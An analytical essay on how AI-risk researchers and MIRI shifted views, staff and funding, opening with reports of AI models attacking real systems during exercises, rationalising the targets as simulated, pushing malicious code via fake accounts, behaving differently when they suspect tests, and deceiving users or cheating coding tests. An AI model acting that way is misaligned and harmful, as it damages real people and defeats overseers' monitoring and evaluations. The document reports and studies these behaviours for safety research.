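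Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

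Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it did not have permission. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

These incidents are not small takeovers. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In these four, the models worked alone, did not try to hide what they had done, and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. But Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that a model would do this. A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's reasoning would also have missed the attack, because it would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

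The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

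### Models that suspect a test

In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum. The newer models may have had better training, or they may be better at noticing tests.

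UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one AISI test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

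A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. But suppose a model causes harm half the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, it will cause harm in 20 of the 1,000, and its makers will measure a rate of 2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will cause harm in 45% of that work.

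Anthropic has tried to look for this with tools that read a model's internal states. It judged that suspicion of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a good test result could correspond to almost any rate between the two in the example.

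Overall, Anthropic has become slightly more worried about misalignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment as low. The models had become much more capable in the meantime, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that their dispositions had got worse.

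Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

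Pessimists care more about the reason METR gave than about the rating, because a superintelligence would not have the limits that made the July models safe. Anthropic itself lists as one of the report's weaknesses that abilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow.

### How Dalrymple changed his mind twice

Dalrymple explained his views to Gabriel Alfour, the co-founder of Conjecture, in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). His earliest position, which he dates to 1999–2012, was that a mind better than humans at everything else would also be better at morality. In 2012 he posted on LessWrong that he wasn't worried about AI, because advanced minds would be drawn to values of their own that were better than human ones.

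AlphaGo's victory in 2016 unsettled him, as did its successor AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. Until 2023 he took both programs as strong evidence that strategic skill could come without wisdom.

Dalrymple now thinks that an AI system can be skilled without being good, but that this usually won't happen in practice. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing before training them towards a goal. He thinks the most efficient way for the models to become good strategists is to learn almost every human concept, including goodness, and resolve the contradictions between them. He believes the best models passed this point sometime between the releases of GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

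He calls what they learned the "natural abstraction of Good", borrowing a phrase from John Wentworth. A natural abstraction is a concept, such as temperature, that very different minds would all arrive at because it describes the world efficiently. If goodness is a natural abstraction, an AI can work out more about it than its teachers know.

Dalrymple says current models are "in the right basin", like a ball that has not reached the bottom of a bowl but will roll towards it. He does not claim that they are good all the time, but he expects them to get better as they reflect on their own values and help to train their successors. He conceded to Vals that specifying a suitable starting point would take gigabits of information, so training from scratch would almost never hit one. This is part of the usual argument that alignment has a tiny target. But he said that human writing contains that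 much information, and that developers have found ways to have models pick out the best of it.

He supports this by comparing two models. OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on human management and automatic scoring, seemed to him less good than Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on feedback from other AI. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

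He also cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers train a model to do something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code, and it starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. Dalrymple takes this to show that models have a general concept of good and bad conduct. That is a fair reading, but the experiments also show that a little training can push a model towards bad conduct.

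His policy views changed along with his view of the models. He thinks the world should have paused in 2023. In his view, freely available models are now close to being dangerous in cyberattacks, biology and the spread of false beliefs, so a pause would leave people without well-behaved superintelligent AI to defend them. He summed this up to Alfour as "it's too late now, the only way out is through".

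He had also lost hope in international governance, because governments had become less interested in AI safety and because he no longer thought anyone could stop powerful AI from spreading. The first reason looked weaker by the end of 2026, at least in the United States, where the public and Congress had become more cautious about AI, but the second does not depend on political opinion.

Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8% for the remaining risk is hard to compare with MIRI's figure of more than 90%. He told Vals that he does not want recognisably human institutions to keep control of the distant future, so he considers some futures successes that people who do want this would count as failures.

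### Alfour's objections

Claude Opus regularly deceived Alfour, both in conversation and when it wrote code, and he expected a million copies of it to deceive him too. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users, but he compared them to a student who makes mistakes in a calculus exam and will improve with practice because they already understand the subject. He blamed the deception on training that rewards models for passing coding tests, sometimes by cheating, and on the hostile instructions that companies often give them.

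Anthropic has since looked for a cause of this kind. It found biased reasoning like Mythos 5's during reinforcement learning, when a model is rewarded for completing tasks, but the problem did not become more common as that training continued. This is weak evidence against Dalrymple's explanation, though biased reasoning and cheating on tests are different faults. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the problem, which fits better with his optimism.

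Alfour also denied that goodness is a natural abstraction. If it were, he would expect people to have settled some long-running moral disputes by now, or to know how to raise children well and get large groups to cooperate. Dalrymple answered that a concept can be natural and still be hard to find. Physicists have not yet reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, but few conclude that nature has no consistent laws. He predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would clear up by 2032, though by his own account the decisions about AI can't wait that long.

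Another objection was that models may learn what people think is good rather than what is good. Alfour argued that as models get better at this, their failures will become harder for people to notice. Cotra (2026) describes a similar problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

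One disagreement was about method. Dalrymple said his confidence had returned over the past year because he had talked to language models about goodness. He thought that existing benchmarks measured goodness badly, and that a person with more than 1,000 hours of experience could judge a new model in about two hours.

Alfour replied that anyone who spends that long with something is changed by it, however clever they are. They pick up its associations and tastes, and begin to imagine how it would react to their thoughts. There is also a selection effect, because people who get nothing useful from the models stop talking to them. So agreement among several experienced users that a model is good may be weaker evidence than it seems.

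Dalrymple accepted much of this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if his priority had been to think clearly, and that some people should avoid them as a precaution. But he thought he was unusually well suited to working out what happens inside the models, and that the stakes justified the risk. To limit that risk, he compared different versions of a model in the same situation, and he had twice stopped for a week to talk to people before going on.

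Comparing versions helps show how the models differ, but it does not test whether Dalrymple's judgment is reliable. If long conversations have made him too generous, he will be too generous to every version. A better check would be to have people with little experience of the models judge records of the models' behavior, without knowing which model was which. Alfour similarly suggested putting models in many real moral situations and classifying what they do.

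In the comments, Dalrymple advised people to insist on honesty from a model and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour thought this advice was harmful, because someone who stops noticing lies may have reached the limit of their ability to spot them. He would be more impressed if a model stopped lying after a user had objected once or twice. The models did not yet meet that standard, since Dalrymple said he still saw subtle deceptions every day and had never claimed otherwise. But Dalrymple believed he could see a more truthful tendency underneath.

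Close contact with the models does not always make people more optimistic. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that AI systems smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years with desires that differ from their overseers', and that humanity may not survive.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares read the same systems

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI differs enormously from humans in how it thinks and what motivates it, even when companies have trained it to sound like people. A model that talks wisely about ethics therefore doesn't reassure them. Training rewarded it for producing such text, and many different inner goals could lead to the same text.

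The pessimists' argument allows for a dangerous AI that understands what people want. In 2022 Soares already expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment would. Understanding ethics is an ability, so he would have expected a clever model to have it.

The break-ins support a narrow part of the pessimists' case, that training can produce a disposition that a model's makers didn't intend and that their tests fail to find. They do not prove the whole case. Mythos 5 recklessly pursued the task it had been given and showed no sign of a hidden aim of its own. A company might reduce that recklessness with better training, as Anthropic seems to have done.

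### Whether an AI will pursue the good it understands

Dalrymple thinks that as an AI reflects on itself and improves, its understanding of goodness will increasingly govern what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect this. They think a more capable AI will get better at pursuing whatever goals training happened to give it.

To illustrate how this makes the same observation count differently, suppose two people each start with 50% confidence that alignment is easy and then see a model that reasons well about ethics.

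| What the person expected of a dangerous AI | Chance of seeing such a model if alignment is easy | Chance if alignment is hard | New confidence that alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grasp of ethics, like AlphaZero | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| A good grasp of ethics, which it ignores | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Dalrymple's view was close to the first row from 2016 to 2023, when AlphaZero was his model of a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the view in the second row. The reasoning in both rows applies the rules of probability correctly.

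In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful to real people and would often attack anyway, which shows that understanding does not reliably control behaviour in today's models. Dalrymple already accepted this, but he claims that the gap between understanding and behaviour will close as models improve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to remain or become more dangerous.

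Researchers could test this by measuring the gap in one generation of models after another, especially as AI does more of the training. Dalrymple would hope for results like the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's recreation, but the rate would also fall if models recognised tests more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need situations that models can't distinguish from real work, and AISI's findings suggest that these are becoming harder to create.

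Even if a test were perfect, the pessimists could still answer, as they have before, that no current model is in a position to take control, so their view is hard to refute before it is too late to matter. Dalrymple's view has a similar weakness, since he can blame almost any bad behaviour on clumsy training whose effects will disappear in better models.

### What it means to follow the evidence

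If expected-value reasoning explains the changes of plan, shorter timelines should usually make a halt more attractive than slower plans. But after AI progressed faster than Dalrymple had predicted, he came to favour speeding up self-improvement.

His reasoning still makes sense given his other estimates. Suppose a halt would leave a 30% chance of disaster, because it might collapse or lead to a bad world government. Someone who puts the risk of carrying on at 90% would expect a halt to reduce the risk by 60 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 8% would expect a halt to increase it by 22 points. News that superintelligence is closer makes the choice more urgent for both of them but does not reduce their disagreement.

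So saying that somebody "followed the evidence" can only mean that the new evidence was surprising given what they believed before, and that they changed their view in the direction those beliefs implied. This is a weaker claim than saying that anyone who saw the same evidence would have made the same change. It is also easy to make after the fact, because a person can choose the earlier beliefs to fit the conclusion.

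Dalrymple wrote in 2012 that advanced minds would be drawn to good values, and Soares wrote in 2022 that abilities would outrun alignment, so neither invented his premise to explain the models of 2026. But Dalrymple returned to a belief he had held before he worried about AI, partly through conversations with the systems he was judging. His change of mind is good evidence that what he saw surprised him, but much weaker evidence that he saw it accurately.

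## Who left, who stayed and what they worked on next

Dalrymple has described his own changes of mind, so they are easy to date. An institution's change of plan is harder to interpret, because it can result from turnover without anyone changing their mind. If turnover explains MIRI's changes of plan, new leaders or staff who already preferred each new plan should have arrived before it was adopted, and those who left should have continued to back the old one.

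### Five leaders and one constant founder

Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked at the institute since 2000. Five other people have led it since then, and Timelines dates most of the handovers.

The plan of building a community seems to predate Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, about two years before the first Singularity Summit. In April 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed a director, he already hoped to attract programmers with his book on rationality. Community building also continued after Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over. But Emerson's departure may explain why the institute later gave less emphasis to Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project.

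Luke Muehlhauser joined MIRI as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He preferred research on strategy until the beginning of 2013, so he did not arrive with the plan to shift to mathematics, which MIRI announced that April. When he left for Open Philanthropy in 2015, Nate Soares took over and kept the same plan. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while still a Google engineer, so others had already chosen the plan when he joined.

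The 2023 change of leader is harder to place in the sequence because it came at almost the same time as the new plan. In October, MIRI (2023) announced that Malo Bourgon had held the top job on a trial basis from February and officially from June. Yudkowsky gave his Bankless interview in February and published his TIME article in March.

Bourgon had worked at MIRI since 2012 and had run much of its daily business for years. In handing over to Bourgon, Soares wrote that growing awareness of AI had opened up political possibilities that he was better placed to use. An employee recalled in the discussion that MIRI had joined the public calls to stop building AGI by late December 2022, mostly on principle, and had become more hopeful about policy during 2023. In October 2023 Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, still thought MIRI was unlikely to set up a policy division, but the strategy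 it published three months later put policy first.

It seems more likely, then, that Bourgon was promoted because of the chance to influence politics than that the new plan came from his promotion. Morale was another reason for the promotion. Bourgon wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they liked best and showed their despair openly, which was hard on the organisation. He thought he could do more to rally the staff.

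Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky lost much influence. Soares became president, and the board made Yudkowsky its chair to reflect how influential his views already were. The board also gave each of the three men a separate budget for technical research, because they disagreed about which research was promising.

### Plans before hires, with one exception

| Change of plan | Staff changes | Which came first |
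|---|---|---|
| April 2013: mathematics | Two people in outreach left between December 2012 and January 2013; MIRI announced research hires in March 2014 | Departures slightly before the announcement, hires after it |
| July 2017: machine-learning agenda set aside | Two researchers left and a third went on leave | Departures |
| 2017: engineering-heavy research | MIRI set out to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019 | The plan |
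| December 2020: end of that push as the main focus | The team was at its largest in 2020, then MIRI scaled back | The plan, as far as the dates show |
| 2023: campaigning for a halt | Communications and governance hires from 2023 | The plan, though the change of leader came at about the same time |
| June 2024: end of the agent foundations team | The team left at the end of the month | The leaders' loss of hope |

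MIRI's new plan probably led to the two departures of 2012 and 2013, so they do little to explain why the institute turned to mathematics. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the Summits, left at about the time the institute sold them. An executive assistant left five days after the April announcement, and MIRI explained that a research institute had different operational needs.

The exception came in July 2017, when MIRI said a loss of staff had changed what it would work on. Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch was on leave, so MIRI planned to do little work over the next year on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, a research agenda it had added in 2016. The loss was unlucky, because companies went on to build their leading systems with machine learning.

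Those departures removed one option but don't explain why MIRI chose the engineering-heavy research that followed. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) attributed the new directions to changes in its overall view of the strategic landscape. It wanted ten new researchers to pursue them, and a year later it reported that it had gained two.

After that push failed, the team shrank. According to *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, spending peaked in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and reached its lowest point in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back.

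MIRI also chose its campaign for a halt before hiring most of the people to run it. At the start of 2024 its communications team was Duleba and Rob Bensinger, and Bensinger had done most of the communications work alone since 2014. Three more people joined by the end of April, including Harlan Stewart, a former mathematics and programming instructor (Stewart, 2024). MIRI kept the same plan when Duleba stepped back from managing the team late that year.

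Hiring of this kind can make a plan hard to reverse. In its account of the team's first year, MIRI said its staff agreed on the need for a global halt but differed a good deal about how to persuade people. MIRI's *Team*, the staff list from 2026, names 21 people below the leadership. Ten have jobs in communications, writing, media or outreach, four work on technical governance, and four have the title "researcher" or "research". If the leaders regained confidence in the mathematical approach, they would need a largely different staff to pursue it.

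### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI kept its agent foundations team during the two years when it had no favourite plan, but said in January 2024 that it had made no effort to expand the team. At the end of June, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and their colleagues left to work independently.

MIRI said in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute. As AI advanced, the two had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in the time available, and had turned to other priorities. MIRI also praised the team for "stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of humanity's most crucial problems.

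Senior managers had looked for ways to keep the researchers. They considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. As sponsor, MIRI would have received and administered the group's funding, so the group would not have needed its own charity, and MIRI could have spent the money only on the team. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. The managers decided that parting ways made the most sense.

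One reader was surprised, reasoning that a pause is useful only if somebody uses the time, so an institute campaigning for one would want researchers working on the problems that had to be solved during it. Bensinger replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and expected to support more. He said it was open to both alignment and non-alignment projects, whether they were valuable with a pause or without one. Its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations, he explained, though he himself thought it was good that the team existed.

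The reader had found a gap in the newsletter's explanation. A shortage of time is a good reason to drop slow research if no halt is coming, but a successful halt would remove the shortage. Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason, which was that they thought humanity should leave technical alignment to smarter successors. Someone who believes that will not expect much from the team even with plenty of time. But the same reader pointed out that those successors would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

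MIRI's reasons for rejecting fiscal sponsorship are less clear, since restricted donations would have covered at least part of the cost. Commenters suggested that a clean break would let MIRI be as controversial as it liked without involving the theorists, and would let the theorists approach donors who disliked MIRI's politics. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be healthier in an organisation that believed in its work. Such an organisation was slow to appear, and a later commenter complained that the researchers still had no institutional home.

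In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) said more bluntly than the newsletter had that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and later on applying for jobs and grants.

He did not change his plan. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He still worked mainly on the old problem of when an AI can trust its successor, which he framed more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another. He wanted to know when an AI that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, and when people are justified in trusting an AI.

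He had changed his mind about secrecy. He felt somewhat burned out after years of private research at MIRI, and he found it hard to see how secret work would affect the world. The idea had always been that if the team found something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from criticism, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to publish more and had begun to open some of his research calls to the public.

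The theorists therefore left with their ranking largely unchanged, as the personnel explanation would predict. But they left because of a decision by people who had once believed in the work. MIRI's *Our Team* names Soares as the main author of most of the agent foundations agenda. He spent years on it before he gave up hope, so he really did change his mind, and the change in membership followed from that.

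Nor did every theorist leave. Benja Fallenstein, who shares the credit for the 2014 agenda, was still on the research staff in 2026.

### Four views of one project

In September 2022 Soares began advising a team of mostly inexperienced researchers. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa were its first members, and Jeremy Gillen joined the following May. All four looked back on the work in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). Since they had the same adviser and saw the same results, their later choices are useful to compare.

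The team first studied the sudden jump in ability that Soares had warned about that summer, then studied how an idealised goal-seeking mind would think. Soares spent roughly one week in six with them, for about four hours a day. They typically dropped a problem after a few days or months because they found it intractable or irrelevant.

Gillen gave an example of the work going well. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. His first version could replace part of its picture of the world with a more detailed one and keep the same goal, but Barnett noticed that it couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, the agent had to predict its own future planning, which brought the team back to the question of how a mind can reason about a later version of itself. They had accidentally found the reason for some of MIRI's earlier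 theory. Gillen understood that theory better afterward, though he didn't think the exercise had produced anything new for other people.

Kwa was disappointed in the whole project. He blamed the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems, and difficulty communicating with Soares, who kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he feared they would help others build more powerful AI. Kwa went part-time in March 2023 and left in September. He wanted clean problems with quick feedback. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he worked on interpretability before joining METR. He is the first author of METR's paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete (ML Anthology, *Kwa, Thomas*), which provides some of the best-known evidence that theoretical work like MIRI's may have little time left.

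Gillen agreed that the team had failed to solve any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. He planned to keep working on the vaguest problems, mostly because few other people did. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he had found in June.

Barnett was also disappointed by the results, but he thought that if MIRI was right about alignment, this might be almost the only kind of technical research that helped. In September 2023, he was trying to work out whether it was simply too hard and "we should just do communications and politics instead". He is now a technical governance researcher at MIRI and a co-author of its work on halting AI. He raised the question before MIRI had published its new strategy or set up the governance team, so he does not seem to have adopted the view because of the job.

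All four learned much the same things about this kind of research from the project, but two stayed with theory, one turned to experiments and one to policy. Their choices differed partly because they had different beliefs about alignment and partly because of temperament. Kwa disliked the lack of concrete problems partly because it made the work less fun, while Hebbar was comfortable working on a question that nobody had yet defined.

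### From logic to genetics

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen moved much further from his training. He was a mathematics graduate on leave from a doctoral programme in logic, and had worked on logical induction before joining MIRI's staff, according to The Org's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years at MIRI he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve alignment. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). In June 2025 the project brought together more than 100 scientists, entrepreneurs and parents to discuss reproductive technology.

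Benson-Tilsen's reason for leaving theory closely resembles the one that Soares and Yudkowsky gave in January 2024, but they put halting AI first and left enhancement for later, while he went to work on enhancement at once. In his profile on the funding site Manifund, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he tells a supporter that he gives substantial probability to a future in which nobody manages to slow AI down but AGI turns out to be hard to build. In that future, he says, ten geniuses in a basement might at least in principle solve alignment, whereas stopping AI would mean persuading a great many people. He adds that alignment might be so hard that worldwide coordination would be easier.

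This depends on having a lot of time. In November 2025 he defended his long timelines against the podcaster Liron Shapira, who supports genetic enhancement but doubts that it will get far before AGI arrives (Shapira, 2025, *DEBATE*). The much shorter timelines forecast in 2026 make his choice harder to defend, except as preparation for a halt.

He still writes some posts about alignment theory, such as *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*. He seems to have changed his mind about who could solve the problem but kept much of his earlier view of what the problem is.

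### Did people keep the plans that suited their skills?

Even if everyone responds sensibly to the same evidence, specialists can be expected to switch plans later than managers and writers. Demski, Garrabrant and John Wentworth fit that pattern. Wentworth has published repeated updates to his plan, which still relies on a theory of agency and abstraction. He worked outside MIRI, so its change of strategy gave him no reason to switch.

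Benson-Tilsen and Connor Leahy do not fit this pattern. Leahy moved from technical work towards policy, although he had helped to found an AI company. Of the nine researchers compared here (these five and the four whom Soares advised), five stayed with theory or planned to, Kwa changed to another kind of technical work, and three left technical alignment for genetics or policy. Nine people whose careers happen to be public are too few to establish a rate, but their choices show that skills did not determine who stayed and who left.

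Beliefs and skills are also hard to separate, because people train for the work they already think important. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Lisa Thiergart argued for technical research that regulators and companies could use. She then founded and led its technical governance team, and MATS's *Lisa Thiergart* describes her later work on protecting AI data centres from hostile states. This work fits both her technical background and the ranking she had stated in public. Aaron Scher moved from interpretability research to ways of verifying international agreements, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. He had worked on alignment for only a short time, so he had less specialised skill to give up.

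An institution can change direction more easily than most of its members can. MIRI could hire writers and governance researchers within months, but Demski could not become an experienced diplomat in that time. So even if they all agreed on the odds, we would expect the institute to change direction while its theorists continued their work, and this difference does not prove that the theorists ignored the evidence.

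Hiring alone doesn't explain the institute's changes of plan. The main evidence is that Yudkowsky and Soares changed course themselves. Both spent years on technical theory, then gave much of their time to a popular book, interviews and meetings with officials. Yudkowsky had backed nearly every plan the institute has had, including the ones he later rejected.

Staff changes may still have mattered, even though the founder stayed. One MIRI employee called the institute "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the ship whose planks were replaced as they decayed. The same employee thought that projects had a chance only when somebody with a clear vision owned them. The machine-learning agenda of 2016 lost too many of the people working on it. Agent foundations still had committed researchers in 2024 but had lost its sponsors among MIRI's leaders. A plan at MIRI seems to have needed both committed researchers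 and a sponsor among the leaders.

### The people who say nothing

Anyone comparing careers this way sees mostly the people who kept publishing. Suppose 20 theorists leave an institute, ten of them still hopeful about theory and ten not. If eight of the hopeful ones keep publishing but only two of the others do, it will look to readers as though 80% kept their view when only half did.

The bias is reversed inside MIRI, because people who accept the new plan are more likely to be hired and to stay. An outsider who compares MIRI's staff with its former theorists may therefore see two groups with firm, opposite opinions and miss everyone who was unsure.

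People may also keep quiet while they are still employed, so apparent agreement among staff is weaker evidence of shared belief than it looks. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought the team had misunderstood something, and that this taught them to express less disagreement. Kwa bore him little resentment, and Gillen valued Soares's mentoring highly. A theorist who had been on MIRI's payroll wrote that the institute had never pressured them, but that criticising the people who paid them was still unnerving.

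The gap in the public record is probably widest for the secretive research push that MIRI began in 2017. One of the people who questioned Kwa said that their other conversations about working at MIRI had also been confidential. MIRI has published the years in which the team grew and shrank, but not what each person who left thought of the plan by then. Some of those who left may be best able to judge whether MIRI gave up on the plan too soon.

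## Who paid, and whether the money moved first

MIRI's theorists needed the backing of one of its leaders, and the leaders needed money to pay the theorists. If donors caused the institute's changes of plan, we would expect them to have changed what they were willing to fund before its leaders changed what they wanted to do. We would also expect an institute with large savings to have changed course later than others, or not at all.

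### MIRI's accounts and its changes of plan

The first three columns of figures in the table come from MIRI's annual tax filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* brings together. The gifts come from announcements by MIRI and its donors. Net assets are what MIRI owned at the end of the year minus what it owed. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets | Large gifts | Change of plan |
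|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | | |
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | | Mathematics (April) |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | | |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | | |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 from Open Philanthropy | Machine-learning agenda added (May) |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 3.75 from Open Philanthropy (October); 1.0 in cryptocurrency | Machine-learning agenda set aside (July); engineering-heavy research |
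| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | | |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 2.7 from Open Philanthropy | |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 from Open Philanthropy | End of the 2017 push as the main focus (December) |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 15.6 and 4.4 in cryptocurrency (May) | No settled favourite |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | | No settled favourite |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | | Campaign for a halt |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | | End of the agent foundations team (June) |

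MIRI can record a gift as income immediately, even if the donor wants it spent over several years. Low income in the years after a large gift therefore doesn't prove that donors had lost interest.

The move to mathematics in 2013 cost MIRI a source of income. Its programmes brought in $295,000 in 2012, probably mostly from the Singularity Summit, and only about $1,200 in 2013, after it had sold the event. Donations rose from $1.0 million to $1.3 million, which roughly made up for the loss. The yearly totals don't show whether the extra donations came before or after the April announcement.

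### A funder with doubts about the theory

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 after an unusually thorough review. It asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess MIRI's recent theoretical work, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Two of the advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, had argued with MIRI's leaders about strategy in 2013.

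Open Philanthropy compared the MIRI output it had reviewed to what a clever, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time for discussion.

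Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave a smaller sum, partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and MIRI had taken the problem seriously before almost anyone else.

In the same review, Open Philanthropy said it might rate MIRI's new machine-learning agenda more highly than agent foundations. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. But MIRI set the machine-learning agenda aside the next year, after losing staff, and from 2023 it made blunt public communication its main work. If funding had driven these choices, MIRI would have kept the agenda and softened its tone.

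In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but the research had persuaded it that MIRI's work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. MIRI had already begun to look beyond theory by then, so a grant made partly because of a theoretical result helped to pay for an engineering programme.

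Money affected the size of that programme. MIRI's spending almost tripled between 2017 and 2019. In 2016 Nate Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising once MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, and by the end of 2018 it had both. The ideas came before the money, though, as Benja Fallenstein had begun an early version of the work by about 2015.

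The next two grants are a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy believed. It gave MIRI $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, the largest grant MIRI had yet received. Both times it saw the pros and cons much as before and let a committee's combined judgement set the amount, so it had not necessarily come to value the research three times as highly. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the 2020 award to February and puts it at $6.2 million, so another donor may have supplied the rest. Ten months later, MIRI's leaders announced that their favourite project had largely failed and that they were giving up on it.

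### The cryptocurrency windfall

In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* announced two gifts worth almost $20 million. An anonymous investor gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. The two gifts made up more than three-quarters of that year's donations.

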